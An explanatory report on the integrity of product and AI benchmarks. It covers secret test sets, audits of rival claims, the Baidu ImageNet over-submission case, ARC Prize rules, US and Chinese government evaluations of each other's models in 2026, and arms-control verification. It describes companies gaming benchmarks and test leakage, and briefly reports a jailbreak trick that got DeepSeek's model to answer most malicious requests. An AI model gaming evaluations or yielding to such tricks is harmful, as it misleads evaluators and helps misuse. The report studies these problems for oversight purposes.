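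## Neutral testers with secret test sets

The AI institutes' joint exercises compared testing methods and did not try to rank developers. Other bodies rank competitors' products under one set of rules and have recorded what goes wrong. Some keep their test material secret, while others publish it and rely on competitors to catch violations.

### NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST tests face-recognition software from companies in many countries, Chinese and Russian ones among them. In the best-known test, the software compares two photographs and judges whether they show the same person. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* and NIST's participation agreement describe how a company enters:

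1. The company adapts its software to a public programming interface, so that NIST can run every entry in the same way.
2. It checks the software with a validation package.
3. It sends NIST the software in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read, along with the validation results.
4. NIST runs the entries in order of arrival, using photographs that the company never sees.

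The company keeps its source code private, and NIST keeps its photographs private, including visa and border-crossing pictures. NIST still makes its method public, which shows that a tester can publish its rules while keeping its test material secret. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) records that the agency published a draft plan and invited comments before a 2024 test of face recognition in video.

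Participation in NIST's tests has grown quickly. *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, a page by the entrant Neurotechnology, counts 702 submissions from 255 companies in the March 2023 results, and a later Neurotechnology page gives 451 developers. Companies have a commercial reason to take part, because many customers expect a NIST result and some contracts require one. AI developers face no comparable pressure to submit to a particular tester.

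NIST runs the test continuously but accepts only one submission from each participant every four months in its main tracks. Participants therefore have little opportunity to submit many variants and keep the one that scored best by luck.

A good result applies only to the software that NIST received. A buyer still has to check that the company sells the same version, as the case of Llama 4 Maverick showed. A foreign company must also trust a US government laboratory with its compiled code and the scoring.

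### Public tests policed by competitors

The computing industry's own testing bodies mostly publish their tests, and each company runs them on its own machines. Secrecy can't prevent cheating in these tests, so the bodies rely on audits, challenges and penalties.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) measures how fast database systems handle work such as orders and payments. At first it required companies to publish a full report of each test but had no procedure for handling violations that readers found. It spent 1990 and 1991 creating one. *Disclosure Requirements*, which TPC wrote for a database test it has since retired, describes the process. A certified auditor reviews the result, and the company files a full report before announcing the result. Any member company then has 60 days to challenge it. A Technical Advisory Board handles the challenge, and the members confirm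 the board's decision.

In 2009, Oracle advertised in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that its software on Sun hardware would beat an IBM system on a TPC benchmark, but it had not yet submitted a result to support the claim. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) announced a reprimand, a fine and an order to take corrective action. The fine was $10,000, according to CIO's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims*. TPC's rules put the burden of proof on the company making a claim, so TPC did not have to show that Oracle's claim was false.

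The fine was probably smaller than the cost of the advertisements, so it would deter nobody by itself. The public reprimand may have hurt Oracle more. eWEEK's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* quotes a TPC spokesman as saying that the council had fined other companies before but had never made a penalty public. A private fine does not help competitors or customers who believed the claim.

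The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) tests processors with programs whose source code every company can read but may not alter. Each company chooses the compiler, the software that translates source code into processor instructions. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler sped up one test program by a method that relied on advance knowledge of the program's code and data and had little benefit for other software. SPEC attached a note to more than 2,600 published results, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. Fudzilla's *Chipzilla caught cheating on benchmarks* (2024) reports that SPEC would also stop publishing results from that version of the compiler.

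Nothing suggests that the measured times were wrong, but they were a poor guide to how fast the processors would run other software. The same problem arises when an AI developer trains a model for a particular benchmark. SPEC had a rule meant to encourage widely useful improvements, but the organization acted only after an internal audit. By then thousands of affected results had been available to customers, and the note came too late for those who had already bought.

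In MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, competitors review one another's results before publication. HPCwire's *MLPerf releases first inference benchmark results* (2019) lists Nvidia, Intel, Google, Alibaba and Huawei among those that submitted to the first round on running trained models, so American and Chinese companies took part under the same rules. One entrant, the chipmaker Habana, told AIwire (2021) that the review lasted a month.

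A reviewer who finds a problem files an objection and discusses it with the company concerned. MLPerf's rules let submitters exclude a deceptive entry by a two-thirds vote, but discourage reviewers from litigating details to get a competitor disqualified. The power to exclude entries looks more like a precaution than a response to a scandal. One recorded dispute, from 2022, was over whether to allow a grace period for late entries. A company that skips the review can still publish its score, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to disclose that the result is unverified.

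Competitors make good reviewers because they know the tricks and gain from exposing them. But each expects the others to review its next entry, which may make everyone more lenient. Companies outside the group have no vote. AI developers could review capability scores this way by letting rivals read the test logs before publication.

### Baidu and the ImageNet server

A secret test can also become less reliable with repeated use. ImageNet's image-recognition contest, an important measure of progress in the 2010s, kept the correct labels for its test images on a server. Researchers could upload their systems' answers and receive a score at most twice a week.

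In 2015, the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58% on the ImageNet test, lower than Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). ImageNet's organisers then found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The organisers said that the results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to take part for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake, and Baidu later dismissed its lead scientist, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

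The organisers described two ways to benefit from extra submissions. A team can pick the luckiest of many similar systems, or it can use the scores to decide what to develop next. With 100,000 test images, the standard error of Baidu's result was about 0.07 percentage points. If the 200 systems had been equally good and their errors independent, luck alone would have made the best one look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is close to Baidu's lead over Google. But 48 permitted submissions would have gained about 0.15 points in the same way. The more serious advantage was therefore probably using the scores to guide development, which this calculation leaves out.

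At NIST's rate of three submissions a year, 200 attempts would take more than 60 years. But a limit works only if the tester knows who is behind each account, and ImageNet's organisers took months to notice that one team was using several.

Even permitted submissions gradually reveal a test. The first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, had only 100 tasks in its secret set, which had not changed since 2019. By late 2024 it had received roughly 10,000 submissions, and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, acknowledged a risk of overfitting, meaning that systems might have become suited to those particular tasks.

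### ARC Prize's rules for AI models

ARC Prize is a nonprofit founded in 2024 by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, who created the puzzles used in its test. In the first two versions of the test, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in 2026, consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* cover American developers and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

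ARC Prize publishes some tasks and divides the rest into two sets. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models over the internet. It keeps the fully private set for a contest whose entrants submit their programs.

ARC Prize's policy addresses several problems that weaken other evaluations. AI companies may donate, but ARC Prize names its donors and gives them no access to secret tasks. When it tests a model before release, it publishes the result within 30 days of the release, and sponsors cannot delay publication. Staff and board members with an interest in a developer take no part in decisions about that developer's models. Three outside academics review the policy and methods, but not each result. If ARC Prize finds that someone has manipulated a score, it can remove the score, announce the removal and permanently ban the offender.

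A neutral tester still has to choose a harness, and that choice can affect the score more than any bias. In July 2026, OpenAI complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping the reasoning and summarising older material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup for every company to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

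By September, ARC Prize was reporting two scores. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses the developer's own memory features. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the higher one shows what GPT-6 Astra can do. The standard run cost about $26,000 and the other about $19,000, although ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000. The cap may be out of date. Because ARC Prize publishes its rules and costs, outsiders can at least notice the discrepancy and ask about it.

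### When the developer can see the questions

NIST receives a company's software and runs it on photographs that stay with NIST. To test a closed AI model, by contrast, ARC Prize has to send its tasks to the developer's servers, where the developer could copy them. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the data, but it cannot inspect their servers, and it admits that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

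This arrangement broke down in June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began keeping prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days to detect misuse. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under those terms. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention with Fable 5.1 (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). ARC Prize's results now include both models. Anthropic had a plausible security reason for the original rule, but whether a neutral test could take place still depended on the developer's terms of service.

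Testers who did go ahead had trouble telling which model they were testing. Anthropic's filters intercepted some questions, mainly about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Depending on the settings, the tester then got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, neither of the scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond isolates what the model itself could do. It scored 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

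A developer can also gain an advantage without seeing any secret tasks. In ARC Prize's test of Gemini 3, the harness presented the grids as plain numbers without mentioning colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours in ARC's code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They believe the public and secret tasks have become similar enough that practising on one helps with the other, but they cannot tell whether any developer intended this or how much it raised scores.

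ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. On the second version of its benchmark, it accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the two scores differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The comparison can expose a system that has memorised the public answers, but practice on similar puzzles may raise both scores and leave no gap.

A separate secret test is more informative. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with familiar mechanics but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning told The Decoder that this pattern is consistent with training on similar games (*Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule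 out a broader gain in reasoning.

ARC Prize's contest avoids the server problem because the organisers run the entrants' programs themselves. In 2025, each team received its official score on the private tasks only once, after the contest had closed and the team had published its code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the second version of the test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winning programs can run offline. Leading developers will not hand over their most valuable models on these terms, but a tester can download an open-weight model and run it without showing anyone the questions.

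### Checking a test that outsiders cannot read

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tailor their models to a test, but it also makes the tester's work harder for outsiders to check. The answer key may contain mistakes, the tasks may suit one company's model, or a sponsor may have seen the tasks, as OpenAI had seen most of FrontierMath. The problem is worse when the tester belongs to one side, as with CAISI, a US government body that has tested Chinese models on PortBench, a non-public benchmark.

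One remedy is for testers to publish the tasks once they are no longer in use. Anyone can then match the file to a fingerprint registered before the test, check the answers and rerun any model that is still available. These checks come late, perhaps after a company has raised money on a false score. Published tasks also become training material for later models, so new tasks have to differ from them in more than details.

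Inspectors from several parties can find faulty tasks before the test. Suppose a tester writes 240 tasks, and inspectors chosen by each rival read a random 40 of them together. If one task in 20 is faulty, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. The tester then discards those 40 and uses the other 200. An inspector who leaks what he has read therefore reveals none of the tasks used in the test, though he may still reveal its style. ARC Prize's academic panel doesn't inspect tasks this way, since its role is to review the policy and methods.

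The rivals could also have a different institution hold the tasks each year, so that none can favour one side for long. None of the bodies described here appears to do this. Each institution should write a new set of tasks, because passing on the same set would increase the number of people who could leak it.

Two custodians, one trusted by each rival, could also work at the same time. Suppose each writes 100 tasks and keeps them secret from the other. If a model scores 85% on one set and 70% on the other, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. One set may just be harder, which the custodians can check by running several other models on both. If only one developer's models show the gap, the rivals have good reason to suspect a leak or tasks that suit its models, and they know which set to examine.

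## Governments testing a rival country's models

American and Chinese institutions have no paired arrangement of that kind for AI models, and each side tests the other's models on its own terms. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, so CAISI has an obvious stake in the outcome. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is a good case study because CAISI took several precautions that a sceptic in Beijing could at least partly check.

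### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with American models on nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from part of the tasks) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
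| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

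On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own set of benchmarks and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the leading models, so DeepSeek and CAISI actually disagreed by two to five months.

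CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. The table partly supports this, since it includes three mathematics contests on which V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5. But CAISI's report gives no date for the commitment and no public copy of it, so readers have to take its word. Registering the benchmarks beforehand would have made that unnecessary. The chart that contrasts the two sets of benchmarks is also selective, since its caption describes CAISI's half as benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags.

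A tester that commits to its benchmarks in advance can still choose ones it expects a rival to do badly on. CAISI already knew from its 2025 tests that DeepSeek's models trailed most in software engineering and cyber tasks, which make up two of the five domains. It has good reasons to care about both, so this isn't evidence of bad faith. Still, a Chinese tester could commit in advance to mostly mathematics benchmarks and honestly report a much smaller gap.

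CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond. CAISI had to run V4 Pro on rented processors, where a wrong setting could have weakened the model without anyone noticing. The matching score makes that unlikely and shows that DeepSeek reported this result accurately. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the match is only weak evidence that CAISI's setup suited V4 Pro on long tasks that involve using tools.

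Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out tests. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, for which ARC Prize supplied the semi-private tasks. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but 34 points behind on PortBench.

V4 Pro's lower score on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek trained on the public tasks, or that PortBench separates strong models from middling ones better than SWE-Bench Verified does. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored almost the same as V4 Pro, with 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. This weakens the case that DeepSeek trained on the public tasks but doesn't rule it out, because contamination could also affect American models.

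### Estimating ability and difficulty together

To turn a table of percentages into a single lag, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. An exam score depends on both the student and the paper, so the method estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at once. Here the students are 35 AI models and the questions are the tasks in 16 benchmarks. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance of success is

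$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The method can also estimate the ability of a model that has not attempted every task, because other models' results help establish how hard each task is. CAISI used it this way to fill in V4 Pro's cyber score.

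It then converted the abilities to a points scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. The lead of GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro is 460 points. CAISI's May report equates 200 points with three times the odds of solving a task, which gives

$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$$

Its July report on another model equates 400 points with ten times the odds, which gives

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14.1$$

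The difference comes from rounding, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 12 to 14 times as high.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 12 times as many tasks. On a task where V4 Pro has a 10% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have about 60%. If V4 Pro has 50%, GPT-5.5 would have about 93%, and if V4 Pro has 90%, about 99%. A large difference in ability will therefore barely show on a benchmark that both models nearly always pass.

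The 95% margin on each score is 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the lead lies between roughly 420 and 500 points, or 10 to 18 times the odds. These margins don't account for the choice of benchmarks, which probably matters more.

Using a single ability number also means assuming that a better model is better by the same amount on every kind of task. The results in the table fit this assumption poorly. Based on total scores, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about five times V4 Pro's on the cyber benchmark, 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified and equal on PUMaC. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes these ratios smaller than the ratio for a single task, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

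The result therefore depends on how much each domain counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. If ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in the calculation, as it is in the table, it counted as much as all the mathematics tests combined. A buyer who needs a model for scientific work should use the science rows instead of the combined score.

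### Objections from the other side

When CAISI published its evaluation, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench, so a Chinese developer could suspect that the tasks favored American models, perhaps unintentionally. The best evidence against this suspicion is the ARC-AGI-2 result, because a nonprofit outside the government created that benchmark and V4 Pro also scored well below Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on it.

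But American companies may have had more chance than Chinese ones to see both secret tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never received the tasks. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks left its control. CAISI notes that a limited number of third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Nothing suggests that any developer used them, but a leak would more likely have helped the American companies.

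The harness is open to dispute as well. CAISI used the same simple one for every model, a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. It capped each attempt at 500,000 "weighted" tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench and the cyber benchmark. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the weights: 100% for tokens the model writes, 23% for distinct tokens it reads and 2% for all input, including material sent again at each step. A model that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 200,000 different ones and receives 5 million in total uses up

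$$300{,}000 + 0.23 \times 200{,}000 + 0.02 \times 5{,}000{,}000 = 446{,}000$$

A model that reasons at length uses up a token budget sooner, even if its tokens are cheap. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, harness and budget.

These choices may not have hurt DeepSeek more than its competitors. Stronger models often make better use of extra tokens, as UK AISI's cyber tests suggested, so a larger budget might have widened the gap. CAISI also used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, including the maximum reasoning effort. In its later test of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the developer's instructions for mathematics, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without them. A hostile tester could have left those instructions out and still described its setup accurately.

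CAISI has a plain political interest in its evaluations of Chinese models, and a Chinese reader could hardly regard it as neutral. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* includes this statement and describes CAISI as a key part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI.

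CAISI has nevertheless published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Across the seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI could have left this comparison out if its only aim were to promote American products.

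### From DeepSeek V3.1 to Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI have used related methods on several other Chinese models.

| Published | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older |
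| July 8, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (cyber only, with UK AISI) | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind leading US models |

The scores in these reports sometimes favor the Chinese model more than the summaries do. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40% on one cyber benchmark, but Kimi scored 50.5% on the other, against DeepSeek's 36.7%. Kimi also scored about 7 points higher than DeepSeek on each of two mathematics tests, and slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of them.

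Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, went public in January 2026 and so had an incentive to impress investors. It claimed that the model's coding ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI published that claim alongside its own assessment, which agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the May evaluation.

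The scores give little support to the idea that China was catching up, although GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag than V4 Pro. The two Chinese models were within about 2 points of each other on PortBench, SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond. GLM-5.2 had a clear lead only in cyber, where V4 Pro's score was an estimate. CAISI nevertheless matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out about four months after GPT-5. The July table also has no scores for ARC-AGI-2, a test on which V4 Pro had done badly, so the change of benchmarks may account for part of the apparent progress.

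The match between V4 Pro and GPT-5 needs similar care. V4 Pro scores higher than GPT-5 on all four benchmarks that appear in both the May report and CAISI's earlier table for GPT-5, including 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI may have changed its setup between the two, which would make the scores hard to compare. If it did not, the eight-month lag must come mostly from other tests, such as the two held-out ones.

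Other estimates were fairly close. The Council on Foreign Relations cited an American lead of roughly seven months in spring 2026, and thought the gap might be widening because US companies were using AI to speed up their own research. By July, CAISI's matches implied a lag of about six months overall and about four months in cyber tasks, since GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on those tasks and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February.

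A lag in months is also less precise than it looks, because it depends on which benchmarks are used. Replacing one or two of them could plausibly change the lag by several months. Statistical error has a smaller effect. If GPT-5 had roughly V4 Pro's score of 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in eight months, or 58 points a month, so the statistical margin of 28 points on a model's score equals only about half a month.

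The test of Kimi K3 was narrower but involved a second government. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted.

On ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most advanced milestone in any task, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. In a 32-step simulation of a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

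Kimi K3 completed the whole network exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate how often Kimi K3 would succeed, since the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%.

CAISI's report two weeks earlier had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment does not explain why the score rose to 24%. The difference is too small to alter the ranking. Britain's involvement makes a purely American bias less likely, but Britain is a close ally of the United States. The institutes also published joint results. Separate scores, like those from Singapore and South Korea, would have shown how far the two testers disagreed.

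### Testing without the developer's consent

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. The developers therefore could not refuse access, recognise the tester, substitute another version or see the questions. A laboratory in any country can download the same files and repeat the public tests if it has enough computing power.

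The tester still has to choose how to run the files. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contest AIME 2026 to check that compression had not weakened the model much. CAISI warned that tests through the developers' own services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

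The developer of a closed model can refuse access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese government laboratory cannot count on having the same access to American models that CAISI has to Chinese ones.

Cooperation from the developer can also raise a model's score. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Customers normally get these models with the safeguards on. A Chinese tester with an ordinary account would see more refusals on cyber tasks and could honestly report a smaller American lead. That tester could reproduce CAISI's public results for GLM-5.2, but not those for the American models.

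Kimi K3 falls between the two cases. Until Moonshot AI published the weights, outsiders could run only the tests that the hosted version allowed. Now that the weights are public, anyone can repeat the tests at whatever budget they like, and Moonshot AI cannot withdraw the weights from people who already have them.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions have focused more on risk than on which country is ahead. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, published a risk report in July 2025 covering Chinese and American models. The report examined seven areas, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and self-replication. For each area, it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross.

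None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or for AI research without human control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It thus avoided treating weak evidence of danger as proof of safety, a mistake critics have found in American companies' reports.

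Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a public monitoring platform in November 2025. The platform covers developers in China, the United States and Europe, and tracks cyber, biological and chemical risks and the risk of losing control of AI systems. It scores a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards separately, then combines them into a risk index. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were among those with consistently low risk.

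That finding broadly agrees with the American one on safeguards. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. A Chinese organisation has little reason to flatter American companies, so its agreement should be more persuasive to sceptics in China than another US government report.

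The results on cyber ability are harder to compare because Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether any model had crossed a warning line, while CAISI tested which was stronger. In 2025 the best American model could solve over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best while both remained below Shanghai's warning line. A combined risk index cannot show which model is more capable either, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may get the same score as a weak model with none. These 2025 results are also too old to describe models like Kimi K3.

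Both Chinese testers have interests of their own. Shanghai AI Laboratory competes with some of the developers it assesses. It also worked with Concordia AI on the risk framework behind its report, so the two are not fully independent of each other. Chinese and American testers could learn more by running the same open-weight models on the same tasks. They could start with a DeepSeek model and OpenAI's gpt-oss, since the weights of both are already public in both countries.

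### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have created a forum where they could arrange such an exercise. Their negotiators discussed AI alongside trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

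US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing had not publicly committed to that agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's summary did not list testing among the subjects. Neither government had announced a separate date for the session or explained what would count as a reportable incident.

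When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced one substantive result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same remarks, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

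He mentioned no agreement on testing models before release, and neither government appears to have published one by early December. Even after a successful exchange of best practices, each side would still rely on its own tests, but the exchange could settle some of the disputes over CAISI's evaluations, such as which harness to use, how many tokens to allow and how to weight the domains. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold back even those. The two leaders could next discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

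## How arms-control treaties checked rivals' technical claims

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for much of the 1980s over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, with each side relying on its own measurements. They eventually let each other's scientists measure an explosion on site. International inspectors also send coded samples to laboratories in several countries to produce evidence that hostile governments will accept.

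### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate took 16 years to approve the treaty. Some senators doubted that the United States could measure the yield of Soviet tests accurately.

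American experts estimated the yield from seismic waves recorded thousands of miles away. The magnitude $M$ of the waves rises with the logarithm of the yield $q$:

$$M = A + B \log q + \text{bias correction}$$

American scientists worked out $A$ and $B$ from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. But hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens the waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does. Without a correction, a Soviet test looks larger than a Nevada test of the same size. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

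In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). Half the necessary correction would still have put the Alaskan test at about 155 kilotons, nearly twice its real size. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed such accusations on a failure to allow for geology.

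Officials also misused the margin of error. Seismic estimates were said to be accurate within a factor of 2, which means 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring over 600, so a government planning to cheat could not know which way the error would go.

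Combining $Z$ independent methods, each accurate within a factor of $K$, reduces the chance error to a factor of

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

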